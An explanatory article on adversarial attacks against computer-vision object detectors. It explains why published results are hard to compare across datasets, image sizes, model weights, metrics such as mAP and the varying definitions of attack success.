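# Why adversarial attacks on object detectors are hard to compare

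## What do object detectors output, and how are they attacked and scored?

An object detector is a computer-vision model that finds the objects in an image and returns a box around each one, with a class label and a confidence score. Driver-assistance systems use detectors to find pedestrians, and security cameras use them to find intruders. An adversarial attack on a detector is a deliberate change to the image, often too faint for a person to notice, that makes the detector miss, mislabel or misplace objects, or report objects that are not there. Researchers have published dozens of such attacks since 2017, and their papers usually report that the new attack outperforms earlier ones.

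Those reports are hard to compare. *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness and Adversarial Training Strategies for Object Detection* (Winter, Martini and colleagues, 2026) surveys the field and concludes that comparing the published methods is "almost impossible" because the papers lack common datasets, detectors and metrics. *A Survey and Evaluation of Adversarial Attacks in Object Detection* (Nguyen, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) reaches much the same conclusion and adds that papers also differ in how many times an attack may query the detector. Much of the difficulty comes from the detector's output, which gives an attacker many more targets than a single label does.

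### From image to boxes

An image classifier returns one label per image, while an object detector returns a list of detected objects whose length depends on the image. Cai, Tan and Asif (2023), in *Ensemble-based Blackbox Attacks on Dense Prediction*, write that list as a table with one row per object and six numbers in each row: the category, four box coordinates and the confidence.

*Phantom Sponges* (Shapira, Zolfi and colleagues, 2022) describes the few steps by which YOLO, a popular family of fast detectors, produces this list. The network first outputs a fixed and very large number of candidate boxes. Each candidate has an objectness score, which is the estimated probability that the box contains any object, and a probability for each class. The candidate's confidence is its objectness times its highest class probability, so a candidate with objectness 0.9 and a highest class probability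 of 0.8, for "dog", has a confidence of 0.72. The software then discards every candidate whose confidence is below a threshold, which is 0.25 by default in the versions the paper attacked.

Many of the remaining candidates still cover the same object. To sort them out, the software measures how much two boxes overlap, usually with intersection over union (IoU), which is the area the boxes share divided by the total area they cover. Identical boxes have an IoU of 1, and boxes that do not overlap have an IoU of 0. IoU can be low even when boxes overlap substantially. If two 100-by-100-pixel boxes start in the same position and one moves sideways by half its width, they share 5,000 pixels and together cover 15,000, so their IoU is only 0.33.

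The last step is non-maximum suppression (NMS), which reduces heavily overlapping boxes on one object, such as three on the same dog, to a single box. For each class, the algorithm keeps the candidate with the highest confidence and deletes every other candidate whose IoU with it exceeds a threshold (0.45 in Shapira and colleagues' experiments). It then repeats this with the remaining candidate that has the next-highest confidence, until none is left.

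Detectors produce their candidates in different ways. A two-stage detector such as Faster R-CNN first uses a region proposal network to pick out areas that may contain an object, then classifies each area and refines its box. Faster R-CNN generates roughly 20,000 regions per image, according to *DPatch* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2018). One-stage detectors such as YOLO and SSD predict boxes and labels in a single pass and are usually faster. Many detectors of both kinds start from anchors, which are preset boxes of several shapes tiled over the image, but newer ones such as FCOS do not use them.

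Transformer-based detectors, the most recent family, rely on attention, a mechanism that lets the network relate each part of the image to every other part. DETR was an early example, and Deformable DETR and DINO are successors. As Nguyen and colleagues point out, these models predict the set of objects directly and do not need NMS, so an attack that works by overloading NMS has no such step to slow down. Variants of this architecture now hold the best results on the main detection benchmarks, according to *Corrupting Attention* (2026), which introduces an attack on their attention mechanism.

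The detector families overlap. Winter and colleagues class DETR, a transformer-based detector, as one-stage because it has no separate proposal stage. The word "transformer" can also refer to only one part of a model. In *Transferable Adversarial Attacks for Object Detection Using Object-Aware Significant Feature Distortion*, Ding, Chen and colleagues divide a detector into a backbone, which extracts visual features, and a neck and head, which together turn those features into boxes and labels. Necks and heads vary widely, but many detectors share a backbone such as ResNet-50, a convolutional network. The Mask R-CNN in Winter and colleagues' benchmark is a two-stage detector with a transformer backbone, while their DETR uses ResNet-50.

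### Precision, recall and average precision

To score a detector, researchers compare its boxes with hand-drawn boxes, called the ground truth. A detection is a true positive if it has the right class and its IoU with a true object reaches a threshold, usually 0.5. Each true object can match only one detection. Every other detection is a false positive, and every true object without a match is a false negative. Precision is the share of detections that are true positives, and recall is the share of true objects that the detector found.

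Precision and recall both depend on the confidence threshold for keeping a box. A detector that reports only its highest-confidence box may have perfect precision but poor recall, and lowering the threshold usually raises recall but lowers precision. Average precision (AP) summarizes this trade-off across thresholds as one number for each class.

Suppose a photograph shows four dogs, A to D, and the detector returns six boxes labeled "dog". The table lists the boxes in order of confidence and uses an IoU threshold of 0.5.

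| Detection | Confidence | Closest dog and IoU | Verdict | Precision so far | Recall so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 | A, 0.82 | true positive | 1/1 = 1.00 | 1/4 = 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.90 | B, 0.74 | true positive | 2/2 = 1.00 | 2/4 = 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.80 | none, 0 | false positive | 2/3 = 0.67 | 2/4 = 0.50 |
| 4 | 0.70 | C, 0.61 | true positive | 3/4 = 0.75 | 3/4 = 0.75 |
| 5 | 0.60 | A again, 0.55 | false positive | 3/5 = 0.60 | 3/4 = 0.75 |
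| 6 | 0.40 | D, 0.45 | false positive | 3/6 = 0.50 | 3/4 = 0.75 |

*Understanding Object Detection Through An Adversarial Lens* (Chow, Liu and colleagues, 2020) describes AP as the mean precision at a set of equally spaced recall levels. The precision at each level is the highest the detector achieves at that recall or above. With eleven levels from 0 to 1, the first six (0 to 0.5) get a precision of 1, the next two (0.6 and 0.7) get 0.75, and the last three get 0 because the detector never finds the fourth dog. The AP is therefore 7.5 / 11 ≈ 0.68. As the levels get finer, the AP approaches 0.5 × 1 + 0.25 × 0.75 ≈ 0.69, and the rest of this example uses that version.

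The IoU threshold matters a lot. At 0.75, only detection 1 still counts, and AP falls to 0.25 although no box has moved.

An attack's effect on AP can also be hard to predict from the image. If an attack deletes detection 1, the second box on dog A becomes the match for A, and AP falls only from 0.69 to 0.63. Ten phantom dogs with confidences below 0.7 would badly clutter the image but leave AP unchanged, because they all rank below the last true positive. The same ten phantoms at a confidence of 0.99 would lower AP to 0.16.

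Papers differ in what they call mean average precision (mAP). Winter and colleagues use it for the mean of AP over all classes at a single IoU threshold of 0.5. Nguyen and colleagues call the average over classes at one threshold AP, and use mAP only for the average over several thresholds. In the dog example, which has one class, mAP is 0.69 under the first definition and 0.47 under the second, using thresholds of 0.5 and 0.75.

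Researchers measure an attack by computing mAP on clean images and again on attacked ones. Detectors start from different clean scores, so a fairer figure is the relative mAP drop, the percentage of the clean mAP that the attack removes. In *TOG*, Chow, Liu and colleagues (2020) report that one of their attacks cut a YOLOv3 detector's mAP from 83.43 to 0.31 per cent, a relative drop of 99.6 per cent.

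### The attack as an optimisation

Training a detector means adjusting its weights so that its errors on known images shrink. The size of the errors is the loss. Chow and colleagues describe their TOG attack as this process in reverse: the weights stay fixed and the image changes. In the notation of Winter and colleagues, the attacker looks for

max L(x + δ, θ, y), over all δ in Δ

where x is the clean image, δ the change to it (the perturbation), θ the detector's weights, y the true boxes and labels, and L the loss. The set Δ contains the changes that the attacker allows. Most papers let every pixel value move by at most a small amount ε, though there are other ways to limit the change, and papers do not all use ε in the same sense. If the attacker wants a particular wrong answer, the objective includes a term that lowers the loss for that answer.

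A detector's loss usually has three parts, and an attacker can work on any of them.

The classification loss rises as the detector gives less probability to the correct class. A common form is cross-entropy, which for one object is −log p, where p is that probability. If an attack lowers p from 0.9 to 0.1, the loss rises from about 0.11 to 2.3.

The localisation loss measures how far the predicted box is from the true one by adding up the errors in its centre coordinates, width and height. In the "smooth L1" form that Winter and colleagues give, an error z adds z²/2 to the loss if |z| < 1 and |z| − 0.5 otherwise.

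The objectness loss measures how well the detector separates objects from background. It covers all candidates, including the many that lie on background. An attacker can hide real objects by lowering objectness scores or create false ones by raising them. Nguyen and colleagues note that some detectors have no separate objectness score and use the class confidence instead.

Different detectors' losses are not on a common scale. Cai, Tan and Asif found that for attacks aiming at a chosen label, YOLOv3's loss was nearly sixty times that of Faster R-CNN. When they attacked both detectors at once, weighting their losses equally, the attack succeeded on 91.5 per cent of images against YOLOv3 and 27.9 per cent against Faster R-CNN.

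### What an attack can do to the output

An attack on a classifier either succeeds or fails on each image. *Beyond Vulnerabilities* (Guo, Qian and colleagues, 2025) defines the attack success rate as the share of attacked images that the classifier gets wrong or, if the attacker chose a wrong label in advance, the share that receive that label. For detectors, it lists several measures, including the drop in mAP, the increase in false detections and the share of objects the detector no longer finds.

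Attacks can make detectors fail in several ways. In a street scene with a pedestrian and a stop sign, a vanishing attack removes the boxes of one or both, which mostly lowers recall. A mislabelling attack keeps the boxes but changes a label; in one of Chow and colleagues' examples, the stop sign becomes an umbrella. A fabrication attack adds boxes where there is no object, which mostly lowers precision. An attack can also keep the labels and shift the boxes. Winter and colleagues describe ShiftAttack as doing this by promoting badly placed candidate boxes over well-placed ones. A "random output" attack succeeds if it causes any mixture of these failures.

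Attacks that slow inference differ from the others because they need not make the detector miss anything. Shapira and colleagues distinguish attacks on integrity (whether the predictions are correct) from attacks on availability (whether the system answers in time). Their PhantomSponges attack floods NMS with small false boxes that barely overlap, so NMS can delete few of them and must process the rest. The attack raised processing time by 45 per cent, while the detector still found 77 per cent of the original objects. On a video stream, the frame rate fell from about 40 to about 16 frames per second.

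Authors disagree about whether an attack succeeds if it makes the detector miss a stop sign but not a pedestrian in the same image. They also use the word "targeted" differently. Winter and colleagues mostly use it for mislabelling attacks in which the attacker picks the new class. Nguyen and colleagues also apply it to vanishing attacks, reasoning that the attacker's target is then "background".

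The richer output also makes detectors hard to attack with methods from classification. Liu and colleagues took a printed-style pattern that reliably fools classifiers and pasted it into a scene, but Faster R-CNN still recognised everything around it. They attribute this to the number of regions, because an attack has to spoil thousands of classifications at once. Cai, Xie and colleagues (2021) add in *Context-Aware Transfer Attacks for Object Detection* that what a detector finds in one place often depends on other objects in the scene. For example, it is easier to make a detector report a false table next to a chair.

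### What the attacker knows and where the change goes

In a white-box attack, the attacker knows everything about the target model, including its weights, and can compute exactly how changing each pixel affects the loss. In a black-box attack, the attacker sees at most the model's outputs for the queries they submit. In a grey-box attack, the attacker has partial knowledge of the model, such as its architecture but not its weights.

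A black-box attacker often builds the perturbation on a surrogate, a different model they have full access to, and hopes that it transfers, meaning that it also works on the target. Some attacks use several surrogates at once, since a perturbation that fools all of them is more likely to work on an unknown model.

Papers don't always agree on these labels. Cai, Tan and Asif call their attack, EBAD, black-box, and so do Nguyen and colleagues. But EBAD tunes the weights of its surrogates by checking the target's loss after each attempt, so Winter and colleagues class it as grey-box. Yahn, Tekin and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Attention Perturbations for Large Object Detection Transformers*, class it as white-box for the same reason. Grey-box seems the most accurate label, because a loss value is more than an ordinary user of a detector would see and much less than the detector's full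 weights.

Most attacks compute a new perturbation for every image. A universal perturbation is one fixed pattern added to any image, which is convenient for video but usually less effective. TOG's universal version reduced the mAP of the YOLOv3 detector mentioned above to 14.16 per cent, compared with 0.31 per cent for the vanishing version. Chow and colleagues call the universal version black-box because the attacker only has to add a stored pattern at the time of use. But they trained the pattern on the same detector they attacked, so the result is weak evidence of how well it would work against an unknown model.

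A patch attack changes only one region of the image, usually visibly, and some patches also work when printed. The idea began with classifiers. *On Physical Adversarial Patches for Object Detection (2019)* describes a 2017 sticker that made several classifiers output "toaster" whenever it was in view. Liu and colleagues adapted the idea to detectors with DPatch, a small square (40 by 40 pixels by default) that disrupts box placement and classification at the same time.

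Seven attacks recur in the comparisons that follow, and four of them need some explanation. CAA, which Nguyen and colleagues call CAT, changes the label of a chosen object and also alters or adds other objects so that the false label fits the scene. EBAD aims for the same kind of mislabelling by balancing its surrogates. OSFD changes the surrogate's backbone features, weakening those over an object and strengthening those around its edges, on the theory that detectors have their backbones most in common. AFOG learns which regions of the image are most sensitive and concentrates its changes there. Yahn and colleagues designed it to work on transformer-based detectors as well as older ones.

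| Attack | Year | Aim | Access to the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPatch | 2018 | Disable detection with a small patch, or make the patch the only detection | White-box; also tested for transfer |
| TOG | 2020 | Random output, vanishing, fabrication or mislabelling, depending on the version | White-box |
| CAA (CAT) | 2021 | Mislabel a chosen object, with a matching context | Black-box: surrogates and 2–6 queries that return labels and boxes |
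| PhantomSponges | 2022 | Add false objects and slow the detector, keeping the real detections | White-box; universal perturbation |
| EBAD | 2023 | Mislabel a chosen object | Surrogates and a few queries; black-, grey- or white-box depending on the author |
| OSFD | 2024 | Random output that transfers to other detectors | Black-box: one surrogate |
| AFOG | 2025 | Random output, with vanishing and fabrication versions | White-box |

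## How much do the dataset, image size and model weights change the result?

A direct comparison of two attacks needs the same images and the same detectors. Published attacks rarely share either.

### Test images and detectors

Most attack papers use COCO or Pascal VOC, two collections of everyday photographs with hand-drawn boxes around the objects. COCO covers 80 kinds of object, and its 2017 edition has about 118,000 training images and 5,000 validation images. VOC covers 20 kinds, and its most common editions are VOC2007 (4,952 test images) and VOC2012. Papers on specialised attacks use other collections, such as BDD100K (street scenes filmed from cars), INRIA (photographs of people) and DOTA (aerial images).

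Winter and colleagues list the test set-ups of twelve recent attack papers, which use ten different combinations of datasets. Only the papers on CAA, EBAD and one other mislabelling attack share a combination, COCO with VOC2007, partly because Cai and colleagues took the set-up for EBAD from the earlier CAA paper. The detectors also vary. YOLOv3 and Faster R-CNN are the most common, but four papers used only YOLO models. Some attacks limit which detectors can be used. PhantomSponges only works with a YOLO detector as its source, and an older attack called R-AP needs a region proposal network, which YOLOv3 lacks.

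Papers that name the same dataset may use different parts of it. Ding and colleagues tested OSFD on 2,000 random images from VOC2012. Cai and colleagues used 500 images for EBAD, each with two to six objects. *Zero-Query Transfer Attacks on Context-Aware Object Detectors* (2022) also reports results on 500 COCO images, while Yahn and colleagues used 5,000 for AFOG. They call these the "test-dev" split, although 5,000 is the size of the validation split. *Distortion-Aware Adversarial Attacks on Bounding Boxes of Object Detectors* (2024) uses both COCO 2017 and VOC2012, and includes YOLOv8, a much newer model than the usual YOLOv3.

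The dataset, image size and model weights change a detector's score even without an attack. The table shows YOLOv3's mAP on clean images in five tests. Three of them use MMDetection, an open-source toolbox that provides many pretrained detectors.

| Source of the figure | Copy of YOLOv3 | Test images | IoU threshold | Clean mAP (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yahn and colleagues | TensorFlow version | VOC2007 | 0.5 | 83.4 |
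| Winter and colleagues | The copy supplied with TOG | VOC2007 | 0.5 | 78.7 |
| Winter and colleagues | MMDetection | VOC2007 | 0.5 | 75.8 |
| Nguyen and colleagues | MMDetection | COCO 2017 validation | 0.5 | 52.8 |
| Ding and colleagues | MMDetection | 2,000 images from VOC2012 | average of 0.5 to 0.95 | 52.1 |

The last two figures are similar only by coincidence, since one comes from a harder dataset with a lenient overlap threshold and the other from an easier dataset with a stricter average. Even the relative mAP drop doesn't correct for an attack that works better on one set of images or one set of model weights.

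### Missing code and old software

The obvious remedy is to rerun every attack on the same images. Nguyen and colleagues tried this, but many authors had not released their code, and much of the released code needed incompatible software. Their survey lists 23 attacks, 12 of which had public code, and their comparison covers five. They ran the original code for only three of these, rewrote TOG to move it from TensorFlow to PyTorch (two software libraries for neural networks), and took DPatch from a general security toolbox. They warn that their results may therefore differ from those in the original papers. They left out other attacks because the code was out of date or the instructions were incomplete, and writing to the authors did not solve these problems.

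Missing code also limits which kinds of attack a benchmark can include. Winter and colleagues included no vanishing attack in their benchmark because they found no recent one with available code.

Old code also limits the choice of detectors. The programs for EBAD, CAA and OSFD rely on early versions of MMDetection that do not include newer detectors such as DINO. Ding and colleagues' installation instructions for OSFD, for example, specify PyTorch 1.12.1, which dates from 2022. As a result, researchers keep using YOLOv3 and Faster R-CNN to create adversarial images, and they test newer detectors mainly on images created with other models. This probably makes the newer detectors look more robust than they are. Winter and colleagues acknowledge this for YOLOX and DINO, which they never used as source models in their tests.

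When rerunning attacks is too much work, authors copy results from other papers. Yahn and colleagues did this to compare AFOG with eleven other attacks on two transformer-based detectors. On a scale where pixel values run from 0 to 1, AFOG could change each value by 0.031, while the listed limits for the other attacks range from 0.039 to 0.078. The number of steps ranges from 10 (for AFOG) to more than 3,000. AFOG comes out far ahead despite its tighter limit and few steps. However, it had full access to its target, while seven of the eleven rivals built their images on a surrogate, so it should have won by a wide margin anyway. We can't tell from the copied results how much of the lead comes from the method.

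### Weights and implementation

A name like "YOLOv3" identifies a network's design but not its weights, which depend on the training data and the training run. Nguyen and colleagues point out that software frameworks supply different weights for the same design and sometimes update them. They therefore used one framework release, MMDetection 3.3.0, throughout.

Winter and colleagues compared TOG's effect on its own copy of YOLOv3 with its effect on MMDetection's copy.

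| TOG version | mAP on TOG's copy (%) | Relative drop (%) | mAP on MMDetection's copy (%) | Relative drop (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 78.72 | – | 75.84 | – |
| Untargeted | 1.88 | 97.6 | 59.47 | 21.6 |
| Vanishing | 17.22 | 78.1 | 66.87 | 11.8 |
| Fabrication | 37.09 | 52.9 | 68.15 | 10.1 |
| Mislabelling, least likely class | 16.44 | 79.1 | 69.68 | 8.1 |
| Mislabelling, second most likely class | 20.53 | 73.9 | 70.24 | 7.4 |

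The untargeted attack removes nearly all of one copy's score and about a fifth of the other's. The ranking of the attacks also changes. Fabrication is the weakest of the five on TOG's copy, but on MMDetection's copy it is stronger than both mislabelling attacks.

Winter and colleagues present the result as a failure to transfer between two implementations of one model, so it doesn't show that MMDetection's YOLOv3 resists TOG. When Ding and colleagues built TOG's images directly on MMDetection's YOLOv3, with two additions meant to improve transfer, mAP fell from 52.1 to 0.4 per cent. Nguyen and colleagues' rewritten TOG, limited to ten steps, lowered it from 52.8 to 21.7. The relative drop for "untargeted TOG on YOLOv3" can therefore be about 22, 59, 98 or 99 per cent, depending on the model used to build the attack images, the number of steps and the test images.

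The test also can't separate the effect of the weights from that of the surrounding code, since two implementations may resize or rescale an image differently before the network processes it. Small differences of this kind may also explain why the vanishing version of TOG left YOLOv3 with an mAP of 0.31 per cent in Chow and colleagues' test but 17.22 per cent in Winter and colleagues' rerun on TOG's copy of the model. Both tests used VOC2007, and the published figures don't show what caused the gap.

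### Image size

Detectors usually resize an image before they process it. VOC photographs are mostly about 500 pixels wide, and software for detectors such as DETR commonly enlarges them until the shorter side measures 800. Some attacks compute their perturbation on the enlarged image. Saving the result at the original size then requires shrinking it, which blends neighbouring pixels.

Resizing an image can erase a perturbation by blending neighbouring pixels. Suppose an attack raises one pixel value by 30 and lowers its neighbour by 30. Blending the two equally cancels the change, whereas if the attack had raised both by 30, the whole change would have survived. Fine, rapidly alternating patterns are therefore weakened most, and optimising each pixel separately does nothing to prevent them.

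Resizing the attacked images removed most of AFOG's effect on DETR. Winter and colleagues ran the attack with a maximum pixel change of 30 out of 255, nearly four times the limit in Yahn and colleagues' own experiments. DETR's mAP was 80.3 per cent on the clean images and 13.23 per cent on the attacked images at the size AFOG used to compute the perturbation. After Winter and colleagues resized the same attacked images to their original dimensions, mAP was 66.56 per cent, so the relative drop from the clean score shrank from 84 to 17 per cent.

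Which figure is more useful depends on what the attacker can access. An attacker who can insert data just before it enters the network would get the first result, while one who has to submit an ordinary image file at its original size would get something closer to the second. Winter and colleagues left AFOG out of their benchmark for this reason. That seems reasonable for a benchmark concerned with transfer, but they don't report the same before-and-after test for OSFD, which also resizes images during the attack.

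OSFD may well cope better, because it randomly rotates, resizes and blurs the image while it builds the perturbation, which favours patterns that survive such changes. When Ding and colleagues removed all three operations from a version built on Faster R-CNN, the average mAP of the seven other detectors rose from 3.9 to 19.5 per cent, which means the attack transferred less well. But they did not test whether the perturbation survives when the image is resized to its original dimensions.

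### Training on COCO and testing on VOC

Many papers attack COCO-trained detectors on VOC images. Researchers don't have to train a detector to do this, because toolboxes such as MMDetection offer COCO-trained weights for download and COCO includes all 20 VOC classes. Winter and colleagues use the same arrangement and describe it as standard.

The COCO and VOC classes still don't match perfectly. When Cai and colleagues test on VOC, they keep only detections that belong to its 20 classes. If an attack makes the detector label a dog as a giraffe, which is a class in COCO but not in VOC, the filter removes the giraffe and the dog appears to be missing. The filter would also remove a giraffe detected where there is no object.

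A bigger concern is that the detector was not trained on the kind of image used in the attack. As a control for their experiments on defences, Winter and colleagues trained the COCO version of YOLOv3 further on VOC2007 images, with no adversarial examples, and then tested it under the same attacks as before.

| Attack on YOLOv3 | mAP with COCO training only (%) | mAP after further training on clean VOC images (%) |
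|---|---|---|
| None | 75.8 | 75.8 |
| CAA, ε = 10 | 12.3 | 28.0 |
| EBAD, ε = 10 | 22.0 | 48.7 |
| EBAD, ε = 30 | 19.3 | 32.7 |
| OSFD, built on YOLOv3 | 6.6 | 8.3 |
| OSFD, built on Faster R-CNN | 22.4 | 23.3 |
| PhantomSponges | 63.7 | 63.9 |

The extra training did not improve the clean score, but it reduced the relative drop under EBAD at ε = 10 from 71 per cent to 36. It barely changed the damage from OSFD. EBAD at ε = 10 and OSFD built on Faster R-CNN look equally strong with the original weights (22.0 and 22.4) but are 25 points apart with the new ones. Faster R-CNN showed a similar but smaller effect. Its mAP under EBAD at ε = 10 rose from 28.9 to 38.0, while OSFD remained about as damaging as before.

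Winter and colleagues conclude that bringing the training images closer to the test images makes a detector more robust to mislabelling. That is plausible, but the attacks may also have transferred poorly to the retrained detector. Further training changes the weights, and the TOG test shows that a perturbation fitted to one set of weights can fail on another. The description of the experiment does not make clear whether the researchers rebuilt the attacked test images for the new weights or reused images made for the original YOLOv3. If they reused them, poor transfer accounts for some of the improvement. The results in the table also fit this explanation, since the extra training hardly weakened OSFD, the attack that transfers best between detectors. Rebuilding the images for each version of the detector would help to tell the two explanations apart.

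The standard arrangement gives little evidence about detectors trained on images from their owners' own cameras, as many real systems are. Some papers do train and attack a detector on the same dataset. *Category-wise Attack* (2020), for instance, trains its detectors on VOC images and attacks them on the VOC2007 test set. But VOC and COCO both consist of ordinary photographs, so even a matched test on either gives little evidence about aerial or night-time images. Winter and colleagues list transfer between datasets, such as changes in weather, lighting and sensors, as an open question for adversarial training.

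### Object size

Datasets also differ in how large their objects appear. Nguyen and colleagues measured how object size affects EBAD, using COCO's size groups. Small objects cover less than 32 by 32 pixels, large ones more than 96 by 96, and medium ones are in between. They built the attack on two surrogates, Faster R-CNN with a ResNet-50 backbone and YOLOv3, and tested it on many other detectors. For a Faster R-CNN with the deeper ResNet-101 backbone, the relative mAP drop was 27.23 per cent on small objects, 16.93 on medium ones and 13.50 on large ones.

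Nearly every detector tested lost more on small objects than on large ones. One version of Grounding DINO, a recent detector that also learns from text, lost 11.89 per cent on small objects and 1.46 per cent on large ones. The exception was YOLOv3 with its standard backbone, which lost 20.83 per cent on small objects and 22.37 per cent on large ones. It was one of the two surrogates, so the attack had direct access to it.

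A dataset's mix of object sizes can therefore change an attack's score. If the Faster R-CNN figures held everywhere, the drop would be roughly 22 per cent on a dataset with 60 per cent small and 40 per cent large objects, and about 15 per cent on one with 10 per cent small and 90 per cent large objects. These are rough estimates, because average precision is not a simple average over objects. COCO has many more small objects than VOC, so all else being equal, the same attack should look stronger on COCO.

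Nguyen and colleagues conclude that small objects are more vulnerable, but this depends on measuring the loss as a percentage. Detectors already score lower on small objects. A Faster R-CNN might typically score about 22 on small COCO objects and 51 on large ones. Drops of 27.23 and 13.50 per cent would amount to 6.0 and 6.9 points, so the large objects would lose slightly more in absolute terms. The percentage shows what share of a detector's score survives, but it doesn't show that an attack removes more small objects than large ones.

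### How many images are enough?

Attacks can take a minute or more per image, so researchers often test on only a few hundred images. Chance affects the result more with a sample this small. For a success rate p measured on n independent images, the standard error is √(p(1 − p)/n), and the true rate usually lies within about two standard errors of the measured one.

Cai and colleagues report that EBAD succeeded on 53.2 per cent of 500 VOC images against the RetinaNet detector. The standard error is √(0.532 × 0.468 / 500), or about 2.2 percentage points, which gives a 95 per cent range of roughly 49 to 58 per cent. With 5,000 images, the range would be about 52 to 55 per cent. CAA succeeded on 22.6 per cent in the same test, so chance can't plausibly explain EBAD's lead.

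Smaller differences are more likely to be due to chance. Against another detector, FreeAnchor, a simplified version of EBAD, which did not adjust its surrogates to the target, succeeded on 36.0 per cent of images, while CAA succeeded on 39.2 per cent. If the two samples were independent, the margin of error on this 3.2-point difference would be about 6 points. Running both attacks on the same images allows a more precise comparison, based on the images where only one attack succeeds, but this requires results for each image, and the paper gives only totals.

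The formula does not apply to mAP, which has no equally simple error estimate. Researchers can instead get a range by drawing many new samples from the test images, with repeats allowed, and recomputing mAP each time. Rare classes are a particular problem because mAP gives every class equal weight. If a class has 20 objects in the full COCO validation set, a tenth of the images will contain about two of them. Missing one could halve the AP for that class and, with 80 classes, lower mAP by as much as 0.6 points.

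Nguyen and colleagues' results suggest that a small sample can make two similarly vulnerable detectors look different. They ran EBAD with the target itself as the only surrogate, on all 5,000 validation images in one experiment and on a random 500 in another. On the full set, Faster R-CNN and YOLOv3 lost almost the same share of their mAP, 22.37 and 21.97 per cent. On the 500 images, Faster R-CNN lost 17.44 per cent and YOLOv3 lost 22.83 per cent, which made YOLOv3 look clearly more vulnerable. Other settings may have differed between the two experiments, but sampling error alone could plausibly produce a gap of this size.

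## When does an attack count as a success?

Two researchers can run the same attack on the same images and detector and still disagree about whether it worked. One might report how far mAP fell, and the other how many objects the detector stopped detecting. These measures can rank the same attacks in opposite orders.

### Absolute and relative drops

Most papers report the fall in mAP, either in points or as a percentage of the original score, and the two measures can rank detectors differently. In Nguyen and colleagues' test of TOG's untargeted attack, Faster R-CNN fell from 58.1 to 25.8 (32.3 points, or 55.6 per cent) and YOLOv3 fell from 52.8 to 21.7 (31.1 points, or 58.9 per cent), so Faster R-CNN lost more points but a smaller share. Someone choosing a detector will probably care more about the score that remains than about either measure of the drop, and Faster R-CNN's remaining score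 was higher.

A percentage is also hard to check without the scores behind it. Nguyen and colleagues print both, and at least two of their percentages don't match the scores. For the YOLOv3 result, they report 60.22 instead of 58.9. For TOG's fabrication attack on Faster R-CNN, which lowered mAP from 58.1 to 45.0, they report 14.77 instead of 22.5. Using YOLOv3's clean score by mistake would produce exactly that figure.

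The size of the drop also depends on which version of mAP a paper uses. Suppose a detector finds every object with an IoU of 0.92, and an attack shifts the boxes until the IoU is 0.62. At a single threshold of 0.5, as in Winter and colleagues' benchmark, mAP stays at 100 per cent and the attack appears to have failed. If mAP is instead averaged over ten thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95, the clean boxes pass nine and the attacked boxes pass three, so mAP falls from 90 to 30 per cent, a relative drop of 67 per cent.

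### Missed objects and false boxes

Some papers count errors directly. The false negative rate is the share of true objects that the detector misses, which equals one minus recall. This rate suits vanishing attacks, provided the paper states the IoU and confidence thresholds.

The false positive rate is less clear, because the name is used for two different measures. Winter and colleagues define it as the share of the detector's predictions that are false. In the earlier example of four dogs and six detections, three detections were false, so the rate is 50 per cent. Adding ten low-confidence false detections of dogs would leave AP unchanged but raise this rate to 13 out of 16, or 81 per cent, so it is a good measure for fabrication attacks.

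Nguyen and colleagues instead divide false positives by the sum of false positives and true negatives. A true negative is an object that is not in the image and that the detector does not report, and there is no way to count these in an image. If rejected candidate boxes were counted as true negatives, ten phantoms among 20,000 candidates would give a rate of 0.05 per cent, and a detector with fewer candidates would look worse for the same ten phantoms.

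Nguyen and colleagues also describe two "blind degrees" from work on a universal vanishing attack called U-DOS. The image-level blind degree is the share of images in which the detector still finds at least one object with enough confidence. The instance-level blind degree is the average number of objects it finds per image. Despite the name, a lower blind degree means a more successful attack.

### One name, many rules

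An attack success rate (ASR), also called a fooling rate, is the share of images or objects on which an attack succeeds, and each paper uses its own definition of success. Winter and colleagues describe several of these definitions. For EBAD, an image counts as a success if the detector gives the attacked object the wrong label that the attacker chose, with an IoU above 0.3.

For ASC, a vanishing attack that changes a few pixels along an object's outline, a detection instead remains correct if its IoU is above 0.5 and its confidence is above a threshold that varies between detectors. An attack that lowers the confidence of a well-placed box from 0.9 to 0.28 therefore succeeds against a detector with a threshold of 0.3 but fails against one with a threshold of 0.25.

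ShiftAttack's success rate counts an object only if no correct box remains and a false positive with the right label still overlaps the object enough. An attack that erased every box would therefore score zero.

The rules also differ in whether they count objects or images. Suppose 100 photographs each show five people standing well apart, and an attack completely hides one person in each. The false negative rate would be 20 per cent. Under the rule used for DPAttack, a patch attack that changes few pixels, an image counts as a success only if every box disappears, so the success rate would be 0 per cent. If hiding one person per image were enough, it would be 100 per cent. The image-level blind degree would not change, because the detector still detects people in every photograph.

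Nguyen and colleagues left the fooling rate out of their experiments for this reason. That makes sense when the figures come from different papers, but a success rate can still be useful if one team applies the same rule to every attack.

Changing the overlap threshold alone can change whether an attack counts as a success. Suppose a person's true box is 50 pixels wide and 150 tall, and after an attack the detector returns only a box around the head and chest, 50 wide and 60 tall. The smaller box lies entirely inside the larger one, so the IoU is 60/150, or 0.4. The table compares this outcome with two others under four rules, for an attacker who wants the label "dog".

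| Rule for success | "Person" box with IoU 0.4 | No box at all | "Dog" box with IoU 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No "person" box with IoU of at least 0.5 | Success | Success | Success |
| No "person" box with IoU of at least 0.3 | Failure | Success | Success |
| "Dog" box with IoU above 0.3 (as for EBAD) | Failure | Failure | Success |
| No box with any overlap | Failure | Success | Failure |

### A stricter rule for hidden pedestrians

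The last rule in the table comes from Cao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Powerful and Practical Patch Attacks for 2D Object Detection*. They argue that mAP and the usual ASR overstate the danger of patches meant to hide pedestrians from a self-driving car. A patch often breaks one good box into several fragments, none of which reaches an IoU of 0.5. In other cases it leaves a single box that covers only the upper body. Under both measures, the person then counts as missed. They argue that a car would still slow down or stop, because the detector reports something where the person is standing.

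Cao and colleagues therefore propose the practical attack success rate (PASR), which they calculate in three steps:

A(person) = 1 if IoU(person, box) = 0 for every box the detector returns, otherwise 0

S(image) = 1 if A(person) = 1 for at least one person in the image, otherwise 0

PASR = the average of S over all T test images

Cao and colleagues test on images in which the detector found at least one person before the attack. They count the attack as a success if it hides at least one person, because a car can hit someone even if it sees everybody else. To support this criterion, they cite a US federal standard for automatic emergency braking, which they say requires a car to pass every run of a mandated test.

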